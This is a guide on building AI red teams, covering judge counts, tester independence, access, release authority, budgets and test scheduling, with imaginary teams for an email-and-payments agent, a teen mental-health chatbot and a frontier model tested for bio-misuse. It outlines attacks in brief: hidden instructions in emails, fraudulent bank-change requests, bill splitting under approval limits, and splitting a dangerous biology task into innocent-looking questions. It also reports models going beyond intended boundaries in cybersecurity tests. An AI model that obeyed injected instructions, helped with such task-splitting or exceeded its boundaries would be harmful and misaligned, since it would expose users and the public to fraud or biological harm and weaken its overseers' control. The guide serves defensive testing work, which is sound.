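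How many judges a test needs depends on whether people agree on what counts as the harm. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on this basis. They found that 69 dealt with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as a leak of private data. One programmer can confirm that a password leaked, but a test for hate speech needs several judges who might see the same answer differently.

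Most teams also need someone who can write code, even if they are looking for medical flaws. CSET's guide examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. More than half of the tools that run tests could use AI to score the answers, but none had built-in support for scoring by people. Nurses using such a tool might be limited to the threats its makers had in mind and have no easy way to record their own judgements.

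### Setting independence, access and authority

How independent a team should be depends on who will rely on its findings and how much the developer would gain from a good result. Engineers choosing which bug to fix next can use their own colleagues' findings. A hospital deciding whether to buy the pharmacy assistant needs testers whom the developer can't overrule.

Some risks may call for a government team. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues recommend a bigger role for public bodies when preventing a harm is very important and both AI companies and outside evaluators have other incentives. Their argument is about who should design evaluations, but it also applies to red teams.

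Outsiders don't always have to run the whole test. OpenAI describes three forms of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their fields. A review of methods, like the one for gpt-oss, costs less than a new test but covers only the questions the company chose to ask.

The team should have enough access to answer the question that the decision depends on. If the question is how well the safeguards work, CSET suggests testing the model both with and without them. The team then needs somewhere safe to run the unprotected version. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in recent cybersecurity tests by two outside partners. Someone on the team should therefore be responsible for containment.

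Before hiring anyone, the developer should check for shared blind spots, because testers who think alike tend to miss the same flaws. It could ask each candidate to list, without consulting the others, the first ten things they would try. If two lists have eight items in common, the developer should probably replace one of those two candidates with someone from a different background. Different lists are a good sign, but people who plan different attacks may still overlook the same danger. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking what blind spots a team may have. Someone outside the team is better placed to answer that.

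The developer must also settle who may publish the findings and who can stop the release, preferably before anyone knows the findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it. But OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

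Few developers will give testers a veto over a release. A reasonable alternative is to require approval from a senior person outside the product group. If the testers advise against release and that person approves it anyway, the developer should publish the reasons.

### Where the published guides disagree

Official guides generally agree that a test's purpose should come first, and those that cover red teaming recommend including subject specialists on the team. They disagree about how far testers should be from the developer. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, a set of suggested ways to manage the technology's risks, NIST asks organisations to verify that testers aren't directly involved in developing the model being tested, a standard that a colleague working on a different model would meet.

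The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) requires the person who plans and carries out the attacks to be independent of the manager in charge of the system. But that same manager sets the budget, assigns the staff and hires any third party, so the attacker has little financial independence. The manager needs to be involved because the team has to know how the system works, but someone else could control the budget.

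In their paper on OpenAI's practice, Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of four benefits of outside red teaming, because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. However, they do not specify how independent of the developer a tester must be.

The guides also give specialists different roles. OpenAI's outside specialists refine or expand a list its staff have already drawn up, whereas the Japanese guide has specialists help write the risk scenarios. For healthcare, it suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law.

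NIST gives the public a larger role. It describes red teaming by the general public, experts, both together, and people working with AI. It says that exercises with the public can work better with large groups, and that experts can check or rewrite the public's prompts. This would suit a developer that can get only a few hours of a specialist's time.

The newest guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), doesn't settle these disagreements. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and advises outside evaluators on tests that a computer marks. It excludes red teaming, expert assessment and uplift studies, for which the choice of people matters most. The network's ten members, which include the United States, Japan and the European Union, have therefore yet to agree on who should be on a red team. The guide does warn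 that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and it recommends comparing automatic marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

### Three example teams

The products, teams and flaws in this table are imaginary, and a real developer would need to adapt them.

| | Office agent that reads email and pays bills | Mental health chatbot for teenagers, in English and Spanish | New frontier model, tested for help with biological misuse |
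|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether it may pay bills under $500 without approval | Whether to launch in both languages | Whether to release it, and with which safeguards |
| Who could cause harm | A fraudster, or a careless employee | The developer, through bad replies to users in distress | An amateur or a trained biologist who wants to spread disease |
| Who could suffer | The company and its suppliers | Teenagers and their families | The public |
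| Seats | Security engineer, machine-learning engineer, accounts clerk, two office workers | Three clinicians, two young adults who had treatment as teenagers, lawyer, engineer | Virologist, biosecurity specialist, jailbreak specialist, designer of uplift studies, containment officer |
| Who pays | The finance director | A health charity | A government institute |
| Who gets the report | The finance director and the board | The board, then the public | The institute and the developer's board, with a public summary |
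| Access | The whole product, connected to fake inboxes and a fake bank | The finished app and its system prompt | Versions with and without safeguards, on secure computers |
| Flaw a worse team would miss | An ordinary-looking email changes a supplier's bank details | A teenager hints at suicide in a mixture of both languages | A series of innocent-looking questions adds up to expert help |

Suppose a company has built an AI agent for its own offices. A security engineer tests it with emails containing hidden instructions, an attack that CSET's guide uses as an example for this kind of assistant. A machine-learning engineer generates thousands of variations of these emails. But a fraudster could send a polite email saying that a real supplier has changed its bank account. That email contains no hidden instructions, so the engineers might think the agent was right to update the company's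 records.

The accounts clerk would know to phone the supplier first. She might also think of splitting a $4,800 bill into ten bills of $480, each small enough for the agent to pay without approval. The two office workers use the agent for their normal work and give it vague requests, because the agent could waste money even when no one is trying to defraud it.

The team needs access to the whole product, since a model that answers questions about fraud sensibly may still pay a fraudulent bill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. With a fake bank, the testers can see which payments the agent made, so most results don't depend on anyone's opinion. A mix of internal and contracted testers should therefore be independent enough. The finance director is a good person to pay the testers because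 she would have to explain any losses.

For the chatbot for teenagers, the clinicians write the cases and judge the replies. One works in English, one in Spanish and one in both, because bilingual teenagers may switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Separate English and Spanish teams might both approve a chatbot that misses English slang about suicide in a Spanish message. The bilingual clinician also scores some conversations in each language to check whether lower scores in Spanish come from worse replies or a stricter judge.

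The young adults play the users. They may remember how a 15-year-old avoids saying what is wrong, and the work is less risky for them than for a teenager now in treatment. Teenagers can suggest cases in supervised sessions without having to provoke harmful replies.

The engineer sets up long conversations, and the lawyer advises on what testers may write and keep. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child sexual exploitation, recommends testing in several languages and over several steps. Where a direct test would be illegal, it suggests lawful substitutes.

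This team needs more independence than the office agent's, because much of the judging is subjective and parents can't check it. Charity funding keeps the developer from rewarding a lenient clinician. But some clinicians may dislike the idea of a mental health chatbot, so the clinicians should mark its replies blind, mixed with replies from human counsellors.

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers typically assess what a model can do before they assess how well its safeguards work. For the frontier model, the biosecurity specialist decides which abilities would help which kind of attacker, and the virologist questions a version without safeguards to see whether it has those abilities. If there is time, the designer of uplift studies measures how much the model helps novices with safe stand-in tasks.

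The jailbreak specialist then attacks the version with safeguards. He might split a dangerous task into a series of questions about why an experiment failed. The answers would look like routine laboratory advice to him. The virologist could recognise that together they would get a beginner past a difficult step, but she might never have thought to split up the task.

A government institute should lead because the potential harm is great and some information about threats is classified. But not everyone on the team needs a security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues say that much of the work of developing biological tests doesn't require one, for example when the test measures how well a model helps with troubleshooting. The public summary should include the conclusions and what the team couldn't test, but leave out any prompts that worked.

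### When money is short

The cost of such teams is hard to estimate. None of the six exercises in Feffer's survey came with a complete price. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* quotes $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full assessment. Forrester sells advice to companies that buy such tests, and its figures date from 2025.

Suppose the company with the office agent has $30,000. At imaginary but plausible rates, it might spend the money like this:

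| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Security engineer, 10 days at $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Accounts clerk, 5 days at $400 | $2,000 |
| Outsider who reviews the scope and re-marks a sample of results, 4 days at $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Fake bank, fake inboxes and computing | $7,000 |

The company cuts the machine-learning engineer and most of the automated variations, and borrows two office workers for an afternoon. Cutting the clerk too would save only 7% of the budget, and the team would probably miss the change of bank details. The right to report without going through the head of product costs nothing, so a small budget is no reason to remove it.

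If a developer can't afford an essential person, it should limit the product instead of hoping that someone else can do the job. The agent could ask for approval before it pays any new bank account, and the chatbot could launch in only one language. CSET similarly suggests restricting what a model may do so that there is less to test.

### When an internal team is enough

An internal team is enough when the company can easily reverse a bad decision and nobody outside the company will rely on the result. Frequent tests are the best example. If an engineer changes the office agent's system prompt on Tuesday, the company needs to know by Wednesday whether the agent still refuses to pay strangers. The Japanese guide recommends repeating red teaming when necessary after changes to the model, its prompts or its security measures, and few companies could hire outsiders every time.

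Ahmad and colleagues also recommend internal teams for the early stages of planning an outside test, and for cases where legal problems or trade secrets make outside testing impractical. The second recommendation deserves some scepticism because the developer decides when outside testing is impractical. For the frontier model, secrecy is a reason to choose outsiders with clearances and secure computers, but it doesn't justify excluding outsiders.

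### Who should test first

Insiders should usually test first, because outsiders are expensive. Suppose the office agent has 60 obvious faults and each takes half an hour to write up. If the insiders don't find them first, the outsiders could spend 30 hours writing up faults the company could have fixed by itself.

But if the outsiders begin by reading the insiders' report, they may just test the same things more thoroughly. To avoid this, they should write their own list of threats while the insiders are still working. An eight-week test of the office agent could run like this:

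| Week | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for obvious faults | Study the product and write their own list of threats |
| 2–3 | Fix cheap faults and write a report | Wait |
| 4–5 | Answer questions about how the agent works | Test the threats on their list |
| 6 | Share the report and follow up leads | Read the report and follow up leads |
| 7 | Repair the agent | Wait |
| 8 | Answer questions | Test the repairs and anything the repairs may have broken |

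The outsiders still need some guidance in week 1. Feffer and colleagues say that specific instructions can bias testers towards what the organisers already consider important, while vague ones can lead to findings that have little to do with real use. The company can give the outsiders facts, such as who uses the agent and which accounts it can pay from, but withhold its list of suspected flaws until week 6.

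The outsiders will probably rediscover some problems that the insiders knew about but hadn't fixed. This takes some time, but it shows which threats appear only on the outsiders' list, and the insiders can add those to their routine tests.

Eight weeks is too long if people may already be losing money or getting hurt. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when harm could come soon and no adequate evaluation exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do it. If the office agent has begun paying a fraudster, the company's own engineers should switch off its payments and start testing that afternoon, and the outsiders can check their work later.
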